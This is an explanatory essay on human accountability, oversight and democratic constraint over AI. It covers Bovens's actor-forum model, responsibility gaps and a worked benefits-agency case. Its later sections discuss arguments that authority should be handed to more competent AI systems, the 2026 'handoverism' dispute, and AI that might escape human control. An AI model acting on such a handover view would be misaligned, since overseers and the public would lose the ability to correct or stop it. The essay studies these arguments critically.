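# Human accountability and democratic constraints on advanced AI: what they require in practice

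## What accountability, oversight and democratic constraint mean

Human accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that identifiable people and organisations must answer for what AI systems do. Democratic constraint means that the public sets or can change the limits on those systems through elected bodies, courts, regulators, votes or citizens' panels. Both ideas come from the study of government and address an old problem. When someone holds power on behalf of others, those people need a way to find out how that person used it and to respond.

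By late 2026, leaders in government, the AI industry and civil society had endorsed some version of human control and democratic constraints on AI. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI. His statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), adds that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had written that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Sam Altman of its rival OpenAI had called gradually handing society's future over to AI a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Trade unions, religious bodies and AI safety groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping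 humans in charge.

It is hard to tell how far these people agree, because control over AI can mean a nurse's ability to ignore an alarm, a company's ability to shut down its model, or a parliament's ability to ban it.

### An actor and a forum

Many writers on AI now borrow the definition of accountability set out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens wanted to know whether the European Union suffered from an accountability deficit, and found that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check.

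Accountability involves an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which is whoever can call the actor to account. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or sometimes a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify the conduct to that forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a forced resignation.

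Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in brain scans. The tool marks a scan as clear and a tired doctor agrees, but the patient was bleeding. If accountability works, the hospital reports the error to the health regulator and explains why it trusted the tool. The regulator asks how staff checked the results, finds the checks inadequate, and orders the hospital to fix them or stop using the tool.

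Accountability fails if any of these parts is missing. Without a definite actor, the hospital blames the software company, the company blames the doctor, and the inspectors have nobody to question. Without a forum, the hospital posts a statement on its website that nobody is responsible for reading. If the hospital has no duty to explain, it can release only the facts that make it look good. If inspectors cannot ask questions, they must accept the hospital's assurance that a doctor reviewed every scan, and will never learn that each review took four seconds. If a regulator inquires but never reaches a judgement, other hospitals don't know whether they should change anything. And if the regulator condemns the hospital but nobody can act on that judgement, the hospital can keep using the same tool with the same checks.

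Scholars disagree over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only handing over information. But the word "consequences" is deliberately broad. It covers bad publicity, ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone, and auditors who rely on parliament to act on their findings. AI companies can meet such a broad definition too easily, since almost any large firm runs some risk of embarrassment, so it also matters how severe the consequence is compared with what the company gains by carrying on.

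Large organisations also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible for it. AI adds more parties. The developer builds the model, the deployer uses it in its own work, and an overseer, the person whose job is to check its outputs, may see only the last step. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, its head, every member equally, or each individual in proportion to what that person did. Bovens thinks individual accountability is the most morally defensible, though it is also the most laborious. Holding the organisation accountable lets a forum proceed even where philosophers would see a responsibility gap, in which an AI causes harm and no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame.

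Writers who apply the model to algorithms have tried to include the people affected by them. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) treats anyone harmed by blameworthy conduct as almost always entitled to demand an explanation. This matters in the brain-scan case because the hospital could satisfy the regulator with a report that the patient's family never sees.

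### Responsibility, liability, transparency and control

People often use "accountability" for things that merely accompany it, such as responsibility and liability. Responsibility concerns duties that someone holds beforehand. A doctor on duty, for example, is responsible for a scan whether or not anyone ever asks about it. Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for damages. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) includes both under accountability, which obscures the fact that liability can be met without anyone explaining what happened. For example, a hospital's insurer may pay a patient's family in return for silence.

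Transparency gives a forum information to use but, as Bovens points out, does not create one. A developer can publish hundreds of pages of safety tests even if no one has the standing to question it about them.

Control means having power over something, and it includes orders, budgets and laws that direct conduct in advance. Accountability is one form of control. It mostly concerns past conduct, though people who expect to be questioned tend to act with that in mind. That may be enough for a hospital, but it offers less where a single mistake could do irreparable damage, so authority over AI also has to include the power to intervene before the damage is done.

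Politicians and companies also use "accountability" as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a count of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found that 50 to 70 in each two-year term had the word in their titles and that most hardly mentioned it again. The article separates accountability as a virtue, a quality of conscientious people, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can demand answers. An AI executive may be thoroughly conscientious without being subject to any such arrangement.

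### In the loop and on the loop

Human oversight is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand, overrule or stop it, so that they can intervene in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight has to be set up deliberately. Someone has to assign the job and train the person who does it, and oversight succeeds if harm becomes rarer or less severe.

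With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019 list both approaches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the older phrase, "in the loop", to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model.

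*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision is made until they act, and on the loop if the decision goes ahead anyway. A system that waits for an operator's approval therefore has a human in the loop, while one that gives the operator thirty seconds to object has a human on the loop, even if the two screens look similar.

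One driver can occupy both positions in the same car. In Baum and Laux's example, the car waits for confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Baum and Laux suggest that setting limits in advance like this may remain workable for AI systems that act too quickly, and on too large a scale, for a person to correct them as they go.

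Neither position guarantees effective oversight. When someone gives approval as a matter of routine, it "supplies no oversight at all", according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. A user who approves the overall plan cannot catch an error in its details, and a user who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the request merely notifies the user, who can no longer prevent the action.

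Crick (2026), a British government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* that a reviewer needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on the disagreement. Crick also considers the person an AI-assisted decision is about. That person may need to know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision, and have somewhere to take the challenge.

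Researchers disagree on whether an approver counts as an overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats approval as a common form of oversight, while Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone outside the process. The dispute is partly about definitions, but the roles of approver and overseer also conflict, because a doctor who must sign every report is part of the process that needs watching. When one person has to do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend placing an independent person at a higher level.

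### Four levels of authority

Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs, specialists who watch for patterns over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. They place management, regulators and government around all three groups. People can be grouped into four levels by what they have authority over.

| Level | Who acts | Who judges | What the judge can do |
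|---|---|---|---|
| The single decision | The doctor, caseworker or other person who uses or approves an AI output | A senior colleague, an appeal body, a court | Reverse the decision, order redress, discipline the person |
| The deployed system | The deployer, such as a hospital or public agency | Internal compliance staff, an inspectorate, a regulator | Demand records, require changes, suspend the system, impose a fine |
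| The company that builds the model | The developer's executives and board | A regulator, a court, a parliamentary committee | Question executives; fine the company or block a release where the law gives that power |
| The state and the public | Ministers, legislators and officials who set the limits | Voters, parliaments, courts | Remove people from office, amend the rules, strike them down |

In the hospital, a radiologist can correct one patient's report, and a safety officer who notices that the tool has grown less accurate can have it withdrawn. Neither can repair the underlying model, which other hospitals may be using with the same flaw. A fault at one supplier could also affect many firms at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

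Some uses of AI do not involve the lower levels. When a developer uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, to help build the next one, there is no outside deployer and no affected person to complain. Burnham warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human direction. Authority over that process has to come from the company or the state.

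The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good. These guardrails cover the duty to inform in Bovens's model, and at least some of the questioning and judging. None includes a consequence, and the British government has so far asked the companies to be transparent. The list is an opening position for talks among G20 countries, so consequences may be added later.

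### How the public sets limits

Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to representatives, who pass it to ministers, who pass it to officials and agencies. Each recipient is accountable to whoever gave it power, so most links in the chain are both actor and forum. For example, a regulator that questions an AI company may itself have to answer to a minister.

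Elected representatives can write limits into law and question the ministers who apply them. Courts can enforce those limits in particular cases. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed legal standards, but courts can also strike down what an elected majority wanted. Regulators and auditors bring expertise and steady attention, but their link to voters is indirect. In a direct vote, the public decides a question itself, usually by answering yes or no to wording someone else chose. In a citizens' panel, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. The panel's influence depends on what officials have promised to do with those recommendations.

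Consultation alone would not meet Bovens's definition, because it gathers opinions before a decision and gives nobody the power to judge the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a scale of public involvement in AI that runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A developer can say it supports public input while offering little more than minimal consultation.

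*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which publishes the principles it trains its Claude models to follow. The paper argues that publication provides transparency, but no democratic body authorised the principles. Careful drafting cannot make up for that, because legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, not skill at making them. The criticism applies equally to any other developer that writes its own rules.

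The strength of the case for democratic control depends on why the public should decide rather than experts. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines one answer, that public decision prevents illegitimate coercion. Defenders of this answer must show that an AI's built-in rules can coerce people at all, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent the wrong. The claim of coercion looks weak for a chatbot that customers can stop using, but it is much stronger for a system that a welfare office uses on people who have nowhere else to apply.

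### Human control and democratic control

A rule that humans must make the decisions can be satisfied without giving the public any say. A chief executive, a general or a head of state could understand a powerful AI system thoroughly, direct everything it does and be able to shut it down at will, with no board, court or government able to overrule them. This would satisfy the rule, although only one person would be deciding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that people in power could use AI to advance their own power-seeking goals, and giving those people an off-switch would not prevent this.

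Some campaigners already separate the two demands. *Say No To Reckless AI*, by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, has separate headings for "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power". Company leaders have been less exact. Altman has called for human control and international oversight, and Amodei for democratic processes, but in the remarks Castro reports, neither names a body that should be able to overrule his own company.

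Elections alone do not provide enough accountability. Bovens distinguishes accountability that lets citizens control their government from accountability that stops power from concentrating, and an arrangement can do well at one and badly at the other. An elected president with sole command of a powerful AI system would face the voters every few years, but little would stop the president from abusing the system without courts, auditors and a legislature able to demand answers between elections.

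The public can also decide that no human will review certain decisions. For example, a legislature could vote, by proper procedure, to let an AI system settle benefit claims on its own. Democratic constraint survives as long as the next legislature can repeal that law. If people could not reverse the handover, democratic constraint would end, however large the majority that voted for it.

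## Arguments about who can answer for what an AI does

A court or regulator can hold someone to account for what an AI does only if someone is answerable for it. For two decades, philosophers have argued over whether anyone can fairly be held answerable for the actions of machines that learn.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle, which most people accept for human conduct, that we may hold people responsible only for what they control. Having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

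The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines who has control by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

Matthias thinks this breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. He imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. No operator gave a wrong command. The manufacturer can say that the learning method was sound and that nobody there could have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings. The error is not a defect either, since a machine that learns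 by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. Society could refuse to use such machines, but he considers that unrealistic.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war, which he thinks can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could pick the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they neither intended nor foresaw. The commander seems easier to hold responsible, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon itself selects the targets, Sparrow argues, punishing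 the officer means punishing someone for a choice they did not make. He also doubts that the machine can be punished, because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to clear its commander of blame without being a fit object of blame itself. He compares it to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. His conclusion concerns future weapons, since he regards the ones that existed in 2007 as comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

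### How much control responsibility takes

Neither the lift's maker nor the commander can predict the particular harm, but they can know that harm of that kind will happen now and then, and decide whether to go ahead anyway. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against an error and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This looks like the weakest step in his argument, because we blame a restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight even though it cannot predict which customer will fall ill.

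Himmelreich (2019) rejects the same premise in the military case. He argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The child-soldier comparison arguably supports him, since few people would excuse an adult who armed a ten-year-old by saying that the child chose whom to shoot. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the pressing danger is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for surrendering their responsibility, which assumes that they still have it.

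Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle, makes no effort to find out what could go wrong, and sends it out, where it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not predict its movements. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only where everyone took reasonable care and nobody meant any harm, and Königs objects that believers in gaps have not said which situations those are. If he is right, responsibility gaps do not excuse carelessness.

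*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* describes a skin-cancer detector that testing suggests will be right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe any single wrong result as expected. If they tested it properly and told clinics the error rate, and the clinics had no better option, a patient whose cancer it misses may have nobody to blame. But careful doctors miss cancers too, so this kind of gap in responsibility existed before AI.

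### Many hands and the nearest human

In Königs's example, an engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle alone. Königs set the case up this way to avoid the problem of many hands, so his reply is incomplete. A duty of care makes careless people blameworthy, but when many people are involved, a court still has to identify which of them were careless.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, warned in 1996 that computers would make this harder. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, recounts how the difficulty arises at four levels. In the companies that produce software, no one person is responsible for all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write its parts, the finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may be in the hardware. Machine learning adds the people who chose the data or trained a model that someone else later adapted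 for another purpose. The paper considers tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is more pessimistic about AI agents that trigger one another's actions, and finds that responsibility in current designs is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable.

When nobody can work out who did what, people often blame the human operator closest to the technology. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that blaming the operator protects the technological system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the press blamed human error although the control room had no direct gauge for a critical water level. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that attention to those mistakes obscured the role of the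 designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to hold humans causally responsible even when an AI had chosen the means to a goal and carried them out by itself. The paper presents this as evidence against the responsibility gap. The finding does show that people will keep looking for a human to hold responsible, but they may still choose the wrong one.

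### Paying and explaining without blame

"Responsibility" covers several things, and one can be missing while others remain. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes a culpability gap (nobody to blame) from a compensation gap (nobody to pay) and an accountability gap (nobody to give a public account). Matthias and Sparrow argue mainly that there is a culpability gap. Even if they are right, someone may still owe the victim money and an explanation.

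Königs doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay for damage they caused. A legislature could, for instance, require whoever profits from an AI system to pay for its errors, whether or not they were at fault. Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would compensate victims without holding any individual liable. A fund pays victims quickly, but if every company contributes the same amount whatever its safety record, none has much reason to make its system safer.

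Giving people money also does not explain why something happened. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were. Königs replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as monuments, a minute's silence, or weapons that kill fewer civilians. Fewer deaths would matter more than any gesture, but a minute's silence would not give relatives the explanation they asked for.

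Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps in responsibility, those that arise from tragic choices. In these choices every option sacrifices something that matters, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People who make them may carry guilt for years, and others may blame them unfairly. Danaher argues that handing some of these decisions to a reliable machine could spare people that guilt and blame, provided we don't then look for someone else to blame. He accepts that companies could abuse this by passing off ordinary decisions as tragic ones, and wants open discussion of whether a choice qualifies before anyone delegates it. His argument may cover a hospital dividing a fixed budget between treatments, but not one that sends a patient home because a machine misread a scan, since that decision had a right answer.

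In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects to Königs that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody. They disagree largely about the word "gap". Königs says that if a gap is problematic by definition, his claim becomes that there are no gaps.

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers and institutions can also try to prevent gaps. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for doing so. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Crick summarises it, that human must be able to understand their role and bear responsibility for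 the consequences.

Suppose Matthias's lift is in a hospital. If it keeps average waits short but makes a patient on a trolley miss emergency surgery, it fails the tracking condition, because the people who run the hospital care about more than average waits. If no engineer or manager both understood how the lift set its priorities and accepted responsibility for installing it, it also fails the tracing condition.

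Meaningful control in this sense does not require a person to approve each journey. The hospital could satisfy both conditions by setting a rule that emergencies come first, testing it, and putting a competent manager in charge. Writing a manager's name on a form would be easier, but it would only look like tracing and would create a moral crumple zone.

Tracing responsibility also requires evidence. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes records that investigators could use after an incident to work out how each AI agent's conduct contributed to it and who had delegated the task. Such records would help a forum identify the people who should answer for the incident.

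### Making the AI itself liable

Current law does not allow an AI to answer for what it does, even when no human seems to fit that role. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, which governs civil claims for harm, treats an AI like any other harmful object. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

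Companies are legal persons even though they feel no pain, so an AI system's lack of a mind cannot be the whole objection to holding it liable. But a company has assets, and its owners and managers lose something when it pays. An AI system normally has no money of its own. Its developer or deployer would have to supply some, and a court could simply order them to pay the victim directly. If their liability were limited to the money they had set aside for the system, they could keep the profits from a risky system and leave most of the damage with the people it harmed.

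A minority of writers still see a case for holding AI systems themselves responsible. Danaher reports that the philosopher Christian List would treat some AI systems like organised groups, which can bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, and that Daniel Tigard is open to attributing some kinds of responsibility to some machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable human owner. If such a system held assets, letting victims claim against those assets would be better than nothing, although a government could also require every system to have a registered owner. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing it becomes impractical. But developers and deployers decide how practical tracing is, so this test would reward those who kept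 poor records.

### A family loses its benefit

Suppose a public agency uses an AI agent to check whether families still qualify for a benefit. A software supplier built the agent on a developer's general-purpose model. A mother receives three months of late wages in one payment. The agent treats the sum as her monthly income and recommends stopping her benefit. A caseworker with ninety files to clear that day sees the words "income above limit" and approves the recommendation.

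| Party | Foresee it? | Prevent it? | Explain it? | Face a sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew the model sometimes misreads documents | Could improve the model and warn against unsuitable uses | Only the model's general weaknesses | From the supplier under contract, or from a court where the law allows a claim |
| Software supplier | Could have expected late wages | Could send unusual payments to a person for checking | Yes, if it kept records | The agency could withhold payment or end the contract |
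| Agency | Knew its claimants' incomes vary | Could run a trial, allow more time per file, and keep paying until someone had checked | Yes, if it demanded records from the supplier | A court or appeal body could order it to repay the family |
| Caseworker | Not from the words on the screen | In principle, by refusing approval | Only what the screen showed | Her employer could discipline or dismiss her |
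| Minister | Knew that some decisions would be wrong | Could delay the system or fund more staff | The policy, but not this case | Parliament or the prime minister could force a resignation |

None of the five could have foreseen this particular family's trouble, and on Matthias's view of control that is enough for a responsibility gap. But late wages are common, so the supplier and the agency could both have tested for them. If they did not, they were careless and there is no gap. The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what it knew and what it told the supplier. It would be much harder to excuse if it had advertised the model as suitable for deciding benefit claims without testing the model for that use.

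The caseworker had the last chance to stop the error and is the easiest person to punish. Sparrow similarly asks whether we can still hold a fighter pilot responsible when the pilot relies on an AI to identify targets and its information is wrong. The answer should depend on what else the person could see. The caseworker would deserve some blame if she had had the payslip in front of her, time to read it and permission to disagree. But she had only a label and a few minutes, so disciplining her alone would make her the moral crumple zone.

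Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A minister could do the same for a benefits system, even for decisions about families the minister had never heard of. The promise would mean little unless parliament could force the minister out when the system failed, rather than accept an apology. The supplier should also remain responsible, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to fix the software.

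Suppose everyone had been careful. The supplier had tested for late wages, the agency had run a long trial, and the caseworker had read a payslip so badly worded that any reasonable person would have misunderstood it. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the family still needs its money back and an explanation. The agency can provide both because it stopped the benefit in its own name. If it refuses, a court can order it to pay.

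## Arguments over letting AI decide when it decides better

The agency that wrongly stopped a family's benefit could repay the money and explain the mistake because people still ran it. But suppose its AI agent, deciding on its own, would have made half as many mistakes as the caseworkers. Keeping caseworkers in charge would then mean wrongly stopping more benefits so that a person could answer for each decision, and in medicine or driving, the same choice would mean more deaths.

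### The competence objection

Set out in steps, the objection to human authority runs like this:

1. Some decisions kill people when whoever makes them gets them wrong.
2. For some of these decisions, an AI working alone makes fewer fatal errors than people do, even when the people have an AI to advise them.
3. If people insist on making those decisions anyway, more people die.
4. Nothing that human decision-making adds is worth those extra deaths.

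Therefore, people should let the AI make those decisions.

The comparison has to include people with AI advice, because a doctor and an AI working together can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 brain scans show bleeding and the AI misses 40. A doctor who checks every result catches 10 of those 40, but also overrules the AI on 25 scans that it had read correctly. The hospital now misses 55, which is 15 more than the AI would have missed alone. Only experiments can show how often real reviewers help.

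Average error rates can also make an AI look safer than it is. A tired doctor misreads one patient's scan, but a flawed model may misread the same kind of scan in every hospital that uses it. An AI could have a better record than people for years and still be more dangerous if its rare failures were large enough. Anyone who claims that an AI makes fewer fatal errors needs evidence about those failures, which is hard to collect because they are rare.

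The claim that nothing is worth the extra deaths looks too strong. Almost any country could cut road deaths by lowering its speed limits to a jogging pace, but none does, because people also want to get to work. Still, defenders of human decision-making have to explain why it is worth the extra deaths, and be able to explain it to the parents of a child who died because a less accurate human read the scan. If their only answer is that a person made the mistake instead of a machine, the parents have every right to be angry.

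The objection is most convincing where everyone agrees on what counts as an error, such as missing a bleed on a scan. There is no such agreement about whether a hospital should spend its money on stroke patients or on newborns, and a machine's ability to read scans better than any doctor is not evidence that it can decide that.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly discussed this argument. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. On this view, if AI proves better than people at work such as curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control of it. Supporters give the example of self-driving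 cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Mills calls the view common inside Anthropic but relies on unnamed sources and gives no count, so her report is better evidence that the view exists there than of how many people hold it.

Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In an essay that year, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems might distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he also said there would be "many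 cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes handing governance to AI but thinks letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is clearly desirable in many cases. Castro reports that he compared rule by AI to autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

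Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits most of his own remarks fairly well. Driving is a task, while distributing an economy's resources is governing in the ordinary sense, though he raised the idea of AI doing this only as a possibility and said its choices could derive from human values. The distinction is less helpful when many small tasks together amount to governing. An AI that assesses one benefit claim is completing a task, but an AI that assesses every claim in the country is running much of the welfare system, because whoever interprets a vague rule a million times largely decides what it means. A legislature would need some way to tell when an AI had moved from completing tasks to governing. It could ask whether people still set the aim and whether they could take the job back.

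Amodei's rivals spoke in broader terms. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei on that point. It is fair to judge all these companies, including Anthropic, by what they do differently in their products, since they are all building systems to take over more of the work and decisions that people now handle.

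Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Neither can know Amodei's private views, but these matter less for accountability than whether anyone outside the company could stop him if he changed his mind.

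### The silent consensus

Mills linked the dispute to the "silent consensus", a phrase from an October lecture at Harvard by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Ball used it to describe a widespread assumption in the AI industry that machines will surpass human intelligence and take increasing control of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry share the intuition that this is inevitable but do not necessarily agree that it is good. He said he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". OpenAI published a version of the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note from Ball that the views were his own.

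Ball's main evidence is that the believers have already been wrong about timing. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He concedes that he could be wrong too, and that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned. His evidence bears on whether and how soon AI will displace people. It doesn't address the competence objection, because the speed of a handover doesn't determine whether it is a good idea.

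In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found after three weeks in San Francisco that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, provided its makers had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably had the aims they intended. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

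Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the AI industry, argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a technology meant to replace human labour, and that "no one voted for this". The companies have already made that decision, so the public can only suggest adjustments. When Anthropic asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Claude, the company remained free to ignore their answers. Lovely also quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might one day have input into those principles, but that he "wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow".

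Lovely's claim that no public would vote for AI is weaker, because it is a prediction about votes that have not taken place. Societies also rarely vote on an invention in advance. They let people build it and then pass laws, which works if the law can still change things afterwards, as it did with leaded petrol. Lovely's complaint is therefore strongest for the systems that the companies say could escape human control, and it applies to OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as to Anthropic.

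### You might be correct, but what makes you boss?

The idea that whoever sees more should govern is much older than AI. *Toward AI that Understands Self and Others* (2026) finds it in Plato's philosopher-kings and in the central planners whom the economist Friedrich Hayek criticised. Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique, sets out the case for it in a form that applies equally well to machines. The argument is that political questions have true answers, that only a small elite knows them, and that those who know them should rule, so the elite should rule.

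The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, though many democrats deny one or the other. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he denies that those people may therefore rule the rest. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. As Enoch explains in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, authority in Estlund's sense is the power to create duties by giving commands. Knowing the right answer does not create a duty in anyone else. A surgeon can be right that a patient needs an operation but still may not operate if the patient refuses.

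The surgeon analogy is limited because a patient who refuses treatment mostly harms herself, while a public that refuses a good policy also harms those who wanted it. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and Estlund argues that whoever does so needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he considered giving extra votes to economists or college graduates. He thought a reasonable citizen could suspect these people of bias, and that this was enough to defeat the proposal, though he did not claim they were biased.

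In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan suspected Estlund of assuming democracy in order to defend it. "Because I know best" seemed to him a much better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan has a point, since being outnumbered does not make anyone wrong. But a vote also lets the losers try again, a merit he does not discuss here.

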